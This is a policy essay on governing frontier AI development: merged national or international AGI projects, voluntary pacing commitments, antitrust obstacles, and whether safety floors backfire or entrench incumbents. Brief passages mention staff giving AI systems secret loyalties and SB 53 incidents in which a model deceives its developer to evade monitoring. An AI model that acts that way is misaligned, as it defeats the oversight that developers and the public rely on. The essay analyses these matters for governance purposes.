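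These designs would also move at very different speeds. MAGIC would start with models at roughly GPT-4's level, look for safer ways to build them, and stop if it could not prove them safe. MacAskill's project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. He wants the project to have a big enough lead to pause later, when AI is rapidly improving itself, and would gladly accept an earlier AGI in exchange for more control over its development. Merging developers would therefore not slow progress under every proposal, and if the later pause never happened, MacAskill's version would have sped up AI development without the expected benefit.

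### Would one project race less?

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson question how much racing a merger of Western developers would prevent, since teams inside one project could still race each other. This seems the least serious of their objections. A team that loses an internal contest loses prestige and perhaps computing time, but its employer does not lose customers, and a manager who can see both teams' work can end the contest. The objection would matter more if governments merged the companies on paper but left their laboratories to compete for the same budget.

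Regulation could also reduce racing between separate developers, so a merger should be compared with a well-regulated industry. Competition has some safety benefits. Companies examine each other's systems for faults and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, and a merged project would have less reason to do either. Hadshar and Davidson think that regulating the bad effects of Western racing is "pretty feasible". But they list this among the main judgements that could be wrong, because good regulation is hard, especially in a field as new as catastrophic AI risk. If binding safety floors fail, their case against merging is much weaker.

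Hadshar and Davidson reason that the larger the American lead over China, the less the United States needs to hurry. Pooling all Western computing power might increase that lead. But China could respond by merging its own developers, perhaps more efficiently, or by trying to slow the United States down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could also slow the merged project. And if the US government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, pausing might be politically harder even with a comfortable lead.

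Theft could also shrink the lead. A single project has fewer security systems to defend and can get the government's best protection, but it is a more tempting target. Hadshar and Davidson do not know which effect would be larger, and they think the government could protect several companies if it chose to.

These objections apply more strongly to a national merger than to an international one. Belfield argues that including allies would make an American project look less threatening, because a government would struggle to prepare a surprise attack in secret with so many partners. MacAskill would invite China to join, though not as a founder, and would offer countries that stopped training frontier models a share of the equity and access to AI services. If a rival refused, the joint project's other options would depend on what each side could verify.

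### The concentration of power

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that centralising Western AGI development would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would give so much power to so few people. When several companies work at the frontier, competitors have the expertise and the motive to expose one another's misconduct. They also have to sell their best models to keep up, whereas a single project could keep its most capable systems to itself. Its staff could more easily give those systems secret loyalties, so that an AI appeared to serve the public while serving one leader. Since an American project would work closely with the government, the same small group might control both, which increases the danger of a coup and, at worst, a permanent dictatorship.

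Even without a coup, people outside the project would have less access to advanced AI, because no competitor would be offering them something better or cheaper. To help with this, the government could let many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, and could forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But the project would sell on these terms only as long as the rules lasted, whereas competing companies have to sell their products to survive. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that would clearly stop a powerful project from ignoring such limits.

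Hastings-Woodhouse proposes safeguards for a national project, including whistleblower protection, an anonymous channel for staff to dispute decisions, and an audit team. These would help most against haste or concealment by managers. They are weaker against a President who wants to misuse the project, since the President commands much of the government that runs it. Authority from Congress would give the board some independence. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project to prepare for internal power grabs, but such a plan works only if enough people inside are willing to carry it out.

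An international project can keep some of its safeguards out of any one government's control. Under MacAskill's proposal, leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them without the consent of two-thirds. A government that seized a data centre might then still not have a working model. These protections might fail, particularly in the half of the data centres on American soil. Under Belfield's proposal, partner countries would depend largely on their right to withdraw, which would protect them much less once the project had achieved its goal.

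Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven properties. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and resistance to misuse, but last on feasibility. The national project is the most secure against theft and the most prone to misuse. These rankings are his own judgements, and he presents them as a contribution to an unsettled debate. They suggest that someone could reasonably oppose a national merger and support an international one.

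MacAskill tentatively prefers an international project led by democracies to both an American government project and regulated private development, though he worries about bureaucracy and abuse of power. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10% and say a higher figure might change their conclusion. Someone who thinks racing developers will very probably lose control of their systems has reason to accept more risk of tyranny to prevent that loss of control.

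Hadshar and Davidson think getting a good version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. They suggest two compromises. A central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share nearly all of its best capabilities with private companies, which would adapt and sell the models. Or the companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable AI.

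## The case for mutual commitments without a law

Both of those compromises need a government to set up a central body. The few companies at the frontier could instead agree on limits among themselves, and probably sooner. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. In September 2026, six companies signed a joint safety pledge with President Trump only 17 days after Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development at the frontier.

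Developers can also correct an agreement faster than a legislature can amend a statute. If a promised test misses the danger it was meant to find, the engineers who discover this can replace it within weeks. Competitors are well placed to watch one another because they hire each other's staff and study each other's products.

A developer gives up little by making a conditional promise ("we will slow down if you do") if its rival refuses. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), quotes an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but added that it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement.

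### What keeps a promise

Suppose the two developers in the earlier game play it many times, and each promises to be Careful for as long as the other is. A developer that breaks its promise gets 62 a round instead of 35 until its rival notices. After that both go Fast, and the developer that cheated gets 20 a round instead of 35.

If a rival notices a broken promise after one round, it is in a developer's interest to keep the promise as long as the chance of each further round is at least 64%. That chance must be at least 80% if noticing takes two rounds, and 90% if it takes four. So mutual promises need developers to expect many more rounds and to be able to see each other's conduct.

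Rivals could also directly punish a developer that breaks its commitment. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race of about 100 steps towards a large prize. Safe work costs money at every step. Unsafe work adds no cost and, in the paper's main example, is 1.5 times as fast, but a developer that takes the risk may lose everything it has earned. At that speed, developers as a group do better with safe work once the chance of disaster exceeds a third. Competition still favours unsafe work until the chance reaches about 78%, so developers need help to choose safe work when the chance is between those two levels.

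Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whichever strategy is doing well. Before two developers race, each may offer to commit to safe work, and the commitment takes effect only if both accept. If one then cheats, the other can punish it by slowing it down, but this also slows the punisher. In the lower part of the difficult range, the winning strategy is to work safely with a partner that has committed, punish it if it cheats, and work unsafely with everyone else. But when punishing slows both developers equally, some developers that commit and then cheat survive. An outside institution that punishes only broken commitments produces similar results.

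The model also supports promises over rules. Sanctions on all unsafe work make developers too careful when the risk is worth taking. With voluntary commitments, a developer can openly refuse to commit and go ahead. However, the model assumes that a disaster harms only the reckless developer, which loses its earnings. If a disaster may also hurt the public, the developers that openly refuse are the most worrying.

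It is also unclear how one AI company would slow another down. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the public reputation of a company that cheats, and they expect legal contracts to secure compliance. Contracts need courts to enforce them, so this version of a mutual commitment still depends partly on law.

### When two firms pace and when they race

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that may restrain themselves without any outside sanction because they share the threat of a disaster. Each firm chooses how fast to advance its capability, at a speed between zero and one. Safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, slower than one, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster may strike at any moment and end both firms' profits for good. Each firm's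 profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

"Pacing" means advancing only as fast as safety research does. Whether it can last depends on the effective hazard, a single measure of how dangerous it would be for both firms to race from the edge of safety. The example uses *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1.

| Effective hazard | In the example | What can last |
|---|---|---|
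| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not pacing |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Either |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not constant racing |

Mutual commitments matter most in the middle row. With a hazard of 0.9 and the discount rate in the paper's example, two firms that start level at the edge of safety each get 0.40 per unit of current profit if both pace and 0.345 if both race, so both prefer to pace. But a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races gets only 0.340 by slowing down until the rival catches up, compared with 0.345 by continuing to race. This is like the version of the two-developer game in which the lone fast developer gets only 30. A believable promise can move the firms from racing to pacing, and neither then wants to break it.

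Faster safety research and more patient firms both favour pacing, so funding safety research may help sustain pacing as well as make AI safer. In practice, though, pacing depends on how large the firms believe the hazard is. A company that thinks it is small is in the top row, where the threat of a renewed race cannot make it keep a promise. The model also counts only the firms' lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about harm to everyone else.

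### Hidden progress and slow news

Companies use their newest models internally before they release them, so a firm can race before its rival finds out. In the middle row of the table, where the hazard is capped, pacing lasts only if this delay is short enough. With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that the promise breaks down once secrecy lets a firm build a lead that would raise its profits by more than about 84%. If the hazard is high enough, pacing can last no matter how long the delay is.

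This gives companies a commercial reason to admit embedded evaluators. An outside group such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which assesses frontier models, could shorten the delay by revealing internal progress to rivals before release. An evaluator that reports only to the company it inspects may improve that company's safety work, but it does not reassure competitors.

*Racing to Ruin* examines delayed news in a harsher setting, where a firm that stops developing can never restart. The danger ends once both firms stop. If each firm learns immediately that the other has stopped, competition pushes the technology only to a certain level. If the news arrives late, the first firm to stop loses profits to a rival that unknowingly keeps developing alone, and the danger continues in the meantime. If the average delay is too long, one possible outcome is that neither firm ever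 stops and disaster is certain.

How long a delay is too long depends on the numbers. In the paper's example, racing firms expect a disaster after one unit of time on average, yet the critical delay is 15 units. Permanent safety is worth so much to these firms that even a small chance of being noticed in time justifies stopping.

Distrust does more damage. In the same example, suppose the average delay is two units and each firm suspects that the other may be irrational and never stop. If each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9%, they always race to disaster. Above about 17%, a firm may be willing to stop first. If each puts the chance at 50%, two firms that are in fact rational will both race forever at most about 4% of the time.

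When trust is very low, better monitoring can undermine an agreement to stop, because it tempts each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped. If the chance that a rival is rational is about 8%, an agreement to stop together can work when news of a rival's stopping takes longer than 2.3 units on average to arrive. The agreement fails at shorter delays, and stopping becomes possible again only when the delay falls below about 0.6. Fudenberg and Koh also point out that a severe but constant risk can't end the race if it persists after both firms stop, because stopping would not reduce it.

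### What companies have promised

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below them. Meta published its framework days before the deadline, so the promise may well have sped up its release. But each company set its own thresholds, several missed the deadline, and the agreement contained no penalty for doing so.

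Anthropic had gone further on its own by pledging to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped this pledge in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is good evidence that a unilateral promise weakens under competition, as the two-developer game would predict. It is weaker evidence against mutual promises, since no rival had agreed to pause in return. It also shows a drawback of terms that can be revised quickly, which is that a company can rewrite a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes a disadvantage.

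Companies have cooperated more successfully on safety work that does not slow them down. Felstead cites a pilot exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models, and an information-sharing arrangement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include both companies as well as Google and Meta. Very few details of that arrangement are public.

The "Pacing the Frontier" statement had gathered 1,386 signatures by September, but it was a request to the US government. The employees who signed it did not promise to slow their own work.

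On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* set out three steps: embedded evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI. According to the lawyer Miller (2026) in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed versions of Amodei's proposal within hours. Altman's pledge does not limit anyone's speed, but it could help to solve the problem of hidden progress if the evaluators' findings reach competitors.

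The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* names the signatories as Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal monitoring of its models' abilities and alignment, in training and in use
- an internal team to check that the monitoring works and that problems get fixed
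- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports of both

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that they did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. They also accepted no penalty for breaking their word. Each company's auditor reports to that company's own board, so rivals may learn little about whether it is keeping its promise. The four layers also do not require a company to slow down when its rivals do. The accord is a set of parallel promises about safety effort, without most of the conditions that sustain a conditional promise in the models.

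Little is public about what the signatories have since done to carry it out. Their talks on safety had begun earlier. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that his company had been talking with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report, the talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety rather than a broader slowdown.

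### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Antitrust law generally forbids agreements between competitors to restrict output, and a pact to delay new models looks much like one. The companies might say they are preventing a catastrophe, but their customers could reply that they are paying the same subscription for a worse product.

At least one lawsuit already makes a similar claim. It accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers. Scripps News reported the suit on 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The accusation is unproven, but it may make executives reluctant to discuss the pace of development at all.

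Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing developers could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Officials have mostly been sceptical. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC): "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." He worries that large companies would use the exemption to keep out smaller ones. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, says genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

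Kanter's answer works well for some commitments and poorly for others. The FTC and the Justice Department said in a 2014 policy statement that companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks, such as the signatures of known threats, without breaking antitrust law. AI developers could presumably share warnings about dangerous model behaviour on the same basis. But the statement covers technical information, not output or strategic plans, and Mondaq concludes that it does not necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate their pace or release dates.

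A company that wants more certainty could ask the Justice Department for a business review of a specific plan, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The department is also reportedly considering new guidance. Miller argues that routes like these leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. But neither a review nor guidance would stop a private customer from suing.

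Congress could pass a law to stop such suits. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. Asianet Newsable reports that the proposal has become part of an annual defence bill. The exemption would protect warnings but apparently not an agreement to slow down. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that companies seeking that protection have approached Congress and regulators about a much broader exemption.

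The legal risk is therefore greatest for the kind of promise that the two Fudenberg and Koh models describe. A company may still slow down on its own and hope that others follow, but it may not be able to negotiate the terms with them. A speed rule set by a legislature avoids this risk because each company would be obeying the government rather than an agreement with its competitors. American law also gives competitors wide freedom to lobby together for such a rule.

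### Which promises could become law

The accord's signatories accept that governments might later write its measures into law. The easiest to convert are those an outsider can confirm exist, such as a published framework, an outside auditor or a board committee. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, already requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks much like those that companies promised in Seoul.

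The companies did not specify in their accord who may act as auditor, what the auditor must examine, who sees the findings, or what happens to a company that ignores them. A legislature would have to settle these points to turn the audits into a binding floor. A year or two of voluntary audits would help legislators decide by showing what audits cost and whether they find anything. But companies might promise only what they already do, and legislators might then copy that promise as the legal minimum.

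A promise to pause at a dangerous threshold is harder to turn into law. Developers who trust each other can move the threshold after every new result, while a law would have to give an agency that power. The condition in "we will slow if you do" is easier to write into law. A legislature could make a limit on development speed take effect only once comparable rules bind the main competitors, although for foreign competitors this would depend on promises between governments.

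Anthropic's abandoned pledge is a good candidate to become law. If every American developer had been under the same legal duty, Anthropic could have kept its pledge without fearing domestic rivals.

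## The case that floors do harm

Turning a promise into law can also do harm. A floor may give some companies a reason to do less safety work, or forbid risks worth taking. Large companies may shape it to keep out smaller ones. These objections are independent of one another.

### When a weak floor lowers safety

For many AI products, one company trains a general-purpose model and another adapts it for hospitals, law firms or banks. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this as a game. The general-purpose developer first decides how much to invest in safety, then the specialist does the same, and they share the revenue from the product. In this game, a low minimum standard that binds only the specialist can leave the product less safe than it would be with no standard.

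In the simplest version, the developer raises safety from zero to *x* at a cost of *x*². The specialist then raises it from *x* to *y* at a cost of (*y* − *x*)². The product earns *y*, and suppose the two companies split this equally. Their profits are:

- developer: *y*/2 − *x*²
- specialist: *y*/2 − (*y* − *x*)²

With no rule, the specialist adds 0.25 whatever the developer has done, because beyond that point extra safety costs it more than it earns. The developer also does best by investing 0.25. The product ends up with a safety level of 0.50, and each company makes 0.1875.

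Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.40, which the product already exceeds. If the developer does nothing, the specialist has to supply the whole 0.40. This costs it 0.16 and brings in 0.20, so it stays in business with a profit of 0.04. The developer gets 0.20 for no effort, which is more than the 0.1875 it made before. It therefore stops investing in safety, and the product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

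The table applies the same formulas to several rules.

| Rule | Developer's investment | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

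When the developer and the specialist split revenue equally, a floor on the specialist alone backfires if it lies between 0.375 and 0.50. Below that range, the developer earns more by investing as before. Above it, the floor requires a safer product than the market would have produced. The harm can be greater when the developer takes more of the revenue. The worst floor lowers safety to about 0.45 when the developer's share is 20%, and to about 0.30 when it is 80%.

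Laufer and colleagues prove that every game with this kind of cost function has some weak floor on the specialist that backfires, provided that both companies would invest in safety without a rule. Letting the companies renegotiate the split once they know the rule doesn't prevent this. But a floor that binds only the general-purpose developer never backfires in their model.

Strong floors on both companies can leave everyone better off. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and both profits rise to 0.25. The companies could not reach this result by agreement alone. If the developer invested 0.5, relying on the specialist's promise, the specialist could stop at 0.75 and make 0.3125, leaving the developer with only 0.125. The developer can foresee this, so it doesn't invest. A law that binds both companies makes the specialist's promise credible, much as a floor does for the two rival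 developers in the earlier game.

This objection therefore applies to weak floors on companies that move later. Anthropic's proposal and the FRONTIER Act avoid the simplest form of the problem because both bind frontier developers, who move first. A law that regulated only the uses of AI, such as medical advice, would be more vulnerable to it.

Backfiring also depends on companies already investing in safety, because a floor cannot reduce effort they would not make without it. Customers pay for a medical chatbot that makes fewer mistakes, but they may pay nothing to protect strangers from a biological attack. A floor is therefore more likely to backfire for ordinary product safety than for precautions against catastrophe.

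### A model in which weak floors do not backfire

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a similar supply chain in which a minimum standard never lowers the final level of safety investment, whether it binds the AI provider or the companies that buy access to its model. One provider sells to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. Accidents, such as unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, cost the agencies money. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce accidents by paying for more safety training data.

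Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues using a simpler cost function and not modelling competition and bargaining directly. In the backfiring model's formulas, the specialist adds the same 0.25 to whatever it receives, so a developer that invests less gets a less safe product and less revenue. A floor on the specialist can remove this penalty for investing less.

Tsoy's agencies instead aim for a fixed level of safety and make up any shortfall themselves. Suppose they want the equivalent of 100 units of relevant training data. If the provider supplies 20 units instead of 40, they add 80 instead of 60. The provider can already leave work to the agencies without a floor, so setting one at 90 gives it no new opportunity to do so.

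The models also differ in when the companies agree on payment. Laufer and colleagues fix the revenue split before either company invests, so a developer that leaves the specialist more work still collects its full share. In Tsoy's model, the companies negotiate the fee after the developer has invested. An agency that faces a larger bill for safety work will pay less for the AI model, so the developer loses part of what it saved. Which assumption is more realistic depends on the contract. Tsoy's fits better when a specialist can inspect a finished AI model before agreeing on a price, while Laufer's fits better when a long-term partner has a fixed share of revenue.

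Floors that are too strict can still do harm in Tsoy's model. They cut profits, which may slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market. But a moderate floor on the provider can raise the industry's total profit. All the agencies benefit from the provider's safety work, but the provider cannot charge them for its full value, so it may invest less than they would collectively like.

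Neither model describes a race between frontier developers. Tsoy's main version has a single provider, assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks. Laufer and colleagues leave competition between general-purpose developers to future work. But both papers support putting a floor on companies that supply models to others, since neither finds that this lowers safety.

A weak law might also do harm by making a stronger one seem unnecessary. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, MichaelDickens (2026) wants an international ban on developing superintelligent AI until it can be proven safe, but thinks light-touch rules may be easier to pass in the meantime. These rules would help a later ban if they gave governments experienced inspectors and better information, but would hinder it if legislators concluded that they had already dealt with the problem.

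### When caution costs more than it saves

A floor that works as intended can still forbid risks worth taking. In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues study a race much like the one in their 2021 paper on voluntary commitments. In this race, reckless work is *s* times as fast as careful work, and a developer that works recklessly throughout has a probability *p* of losing its earnings in a disaster.

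When the final prize is much larger than the income along the way, the results depend only on *s* and *p*. Two reckless developers share the prize just as two careful ones do, but they reach it *s* times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − *p*. Developers as a group therefore do better by working carefully when *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or equivalently when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*.

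Competition favours reckless work over a wider range. A reckless developer wins the whole prize against a careful rival and half the prize against a reckless one, for a total of one and a half prizes across the two cases. A careful developer wins half the prize against a careful rival and nothing against a reckless one. If developers tend to copy whichever strategy does better, careful work spreads only when 3*s*(1 − *p*) < 1, which means *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

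A rule that enforces caution helps the developers only when *p* lies between these two thresholds:

| Speed of reckless work | A rule slows useful work if *p* is | A rule helps if *p* is | Developers are careful anyway if *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | below 17% | 17–72% | above 72% |
| 1.5 times | below 33% | 33–78% | above 78% |
| 2 times | below 50% | 50–83% | above 83% |
| 3 times | below 67% | 67–89% | above 89% |

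Suppose reckless work is 1.5 times as fast. If the chance of disaster is 10%, reckless developers earn 1.35 times as much as careful ones, so a rule that makes them all careful cuts their earnings by about a quarter. If the chance is 60%, they earn 0.6 times as much, and the same rule raises their earnings by two-thirds.

The case for a rule is stronger when more developers compete, because a reckless developer is then more likely to win the race. Han and colleagues find that with more competitors, a rule helps over a wider range, and the range in which developers are careful without one disappears.

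The best policy in the model is different when the prize is so distant that regular income matters more. Developers may then be too careful, and close monitoring can make this worse, so the paper recommends encouraging more risk-taking in some cases. If Amodei is right that progress has become drastically faster, the version with a nearby prize probably fits today's race better.

The main weakness of this objection is its measure of welfare, the developers' average payoff. By that measure, a 60% chance of disaster is acceptable if it triples the speed of development, as the bottom row of the table shows. Han and colleagues get similar results for a race with a near prize when the developers share the harm from a disaster, but that still leaves out harm to the public.

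If a disaster harmed outsiders ten times as much as it harmed the developer, counting that harm would lower the risk worth taking from 33% to about 3% when reckless work is 1.5 times as fast. The risk worth taking would be far lower for a disaster that killed many people.

The objection remains strong for rules that address minor risks or require ineffective precautions. Amodei thinks stricter laws in 2023 and 2024 would probably have done this. A regulator also has to choose a floor without knowing *p*. It can limit the harm from a mistake by requiring relatively cheap tests of every frontier model, and longer delays only for models that the tests show to be dangerous. Voluntary commitments avoid over-regulation more completely, but the most dangerous developer can refuse them.

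### Punishing reckless developers or rewarding careful ones

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), a careful developer can give up some of its own speed to slow down a reckless rival, as in the 2021 model. It can also give up a similar amount of speed to help a careful rival go faster, by sharing knowledge or staff.

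Punishment severe enough to halt a reckless rival makes careful work the favoured strategy throughout the range where a rule would help, even if the punisher halts as well. The reckless developer loses its advantage because it can no longer win the prize from a developer that punishes it. But punishment can suppress innovation by deterring risks that were worth taking. Rewards avoid this problem in several scenarios that Han and colleagues study, and they can speed up development while keeping it safe.

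A government could apply the same idea by giving subsidised computing power to developers that pass an audit, but this could be expensive. In the earlier two-developer game, each developer would need a reward above 28 to make Careful the better choice whatever its rival does. The government would therefore pay more than 56 in total, compared with the developers' combined payoff of 70 from being careful. An expected penalty of the same size would change their choices in the same way, and neither would pay it if both complied. Tsoy similarly finds that subsidies can raise safety investment and profits but need public money.

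Han and colleagues count faster development as a benefit of rewards, but someone who wants a speed rule would see it as a harm. A reward of extra computing power would help a careful developer reach dangerous capabilities sooner. If safety research did not keep up, the reward could increase the danger even though every recipient had passed its audit. A government could reduce this problem by paying for safety staff or outside testing instead, although a developer might then move its own money from safety to capabilities.

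### Rules that keep rivals out

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry rather than the public. Frontier AI seems especially vulnerable because many of the people who know how to test the most capable models work for the companies that build them. A legislature that relies on their advice may require the methods those companies already use. A new competitor would then have to copy those methods even if it had found a cheaper way to make its model equally safe. Andrew Ferguson of the FTC expressed a similar suspicion when he called the request for an antitrust exemption "moat-digging".

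In the backfiring model, a floor of 0.49 on the specialist makes the product slightly less safe, but it raises the general-purpose developer's profit from 0.188 to 0.245 and leaves the specialist with almost nothing. The developer would have good reason to lobby for such a rule and call it a safety measure, so a company's support is weak evidence that a rule protects the public.

A company's support for floors is weak evidence of regulatory capture. In Laufer and colleagues' model, both companies gain from strong floors that apply to both, and each would pay up to about 0.06, in the model's units, to have them. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies openly ask for regulation. A better way to judge a proposal is to ask what new things it would require of its supporters, and whether a competitor could meet the same standard by other means.

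A fair rule can still make it harder for new developers to enter the market. Suppose a startup has $300 million in the bank and spends $30 million a month. A compulsory three-month test before its first release would use up $90 million, or 30% of its cash, before it has any customers. Investors who expect this may decide not to fund the company. An established developer can pay for the same delay out of its sales.

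Barriers to entry can have some safety benefit, since extra competitors can make a race more harmful in the models of Han and colleagues and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. But one of the main reasons to prefer a floor to a merger is that a floor keeps power dispersed. If a captured regulator protected two or three large companies from new competitors, those companies would gain much of the power of a single project without the public control that some designs for such a project include.

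Defenders of floors usually reply that recent laws and proposals reserve their main duties for large developers, as California's SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework all do. Most startups fall well below the thresholds, so it is hard to argue that the rules are mainly a way to stop them.

This reply is less convincing for a company large enough to challenge the leaders. Such a company may lose its exemption while it is still much smaller than they are, and then take on new duties just as it becomes a serious competitor. Tiers like those in the FRONTIER Act soften this change but do not remove it. Exemptions also do not stop large companies from influencing the content of the tests that a challenger will eventually have to pass. To prevent that, the regulator needs its own experts and needs to let smaller developers and outside researchers comment on proposed standards before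 they take effect.

Exemptions also reduce the floor's coverage, and an exempt developer that can work near the frontier puts pressure on every developer the floor binds. The choice of threshold affects how many such developers are exempt. The FRONTIER Act defines a "large" developer as one with both substantial revenue and substantial spending, so it would exclude a laboratory that had spent billions on research but sold nothing. Anthropic's framework would cover that laboratory once it trained a large enough model, because high spending is enough without high revenue. Anthropic's approach protects small startups almost as well and exempts fewer of the developers that could build a dangerous model.

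## Whether alignment measures can be specified and checked

A safety floor can cover every developer that matters and still fail if the law can't describe careful work, or if nobody can tell whether a developer has done it. A legislature can regulate the procedure a developer follows, the resources it puts into safety, its models' test results, or the risk assessors think it is taking.

| Type of rule | What an inspector sees | How a developer could comply without becoming safer |
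|---|---|---|
| Procedure (publish and follow a safety plan) | The plan, and records of whether staff followed it | Write an undemanding plan |
| Inputs (spend a share of computing power on safety) | Logs of what the computers ran | Relabel other research as safety research, or do useless safety research |
| Test results (stay within set scores) | Scores, and perhaps the model itself | Train the model for the test, or test too gently to find its full ability |
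| Estimated risk (stay below a set probability of disaster) | The developer's evidence and the assessors' reasoning | Persuade the assessors |

Procedure is the easiest of these to check. Estimated risk is the closest to what the public cares about, and the hardest to check.

### What California and the European Union require

The laws now in force mostly regulate procedure. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) places its main duties on developers that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

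SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, safeguards, outside assessment and protection against theft, but the law does not set the thresholds or choose the tests. A company that finds its own framework too demanding can weaken it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under these terms, Anthropic could have dropped its pledge to pause.

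Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. These incidents include cases where a model, outside a test meant to provoke such behavior, deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The state will learn of such deception only if the developer notices it.

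The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. The European Commission says the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to a small number of companies.

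The Code is stricter than SB 53 because a signatory may develop, sell or use a model only after determining that its risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and assess the risks again. But the signatory writes the criteria for acceptable risk. For each of the main risks, it defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and adds a safety margin. It can estimate the risk with a word such as "moderate" instead of a number.

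Suppose one developer won't sell a model that gives a novice more help with a biological weapon than a search engine does, and another won't sell a model only if it can guide the novice through every step. Both can follow their own plans, yet the second will sell a model that the first would hold back. The Code requires criteria to be "appropriate", so a European official could object to the second developer's criteria, but a Californian official would have fewer grounds to object under SB 53.

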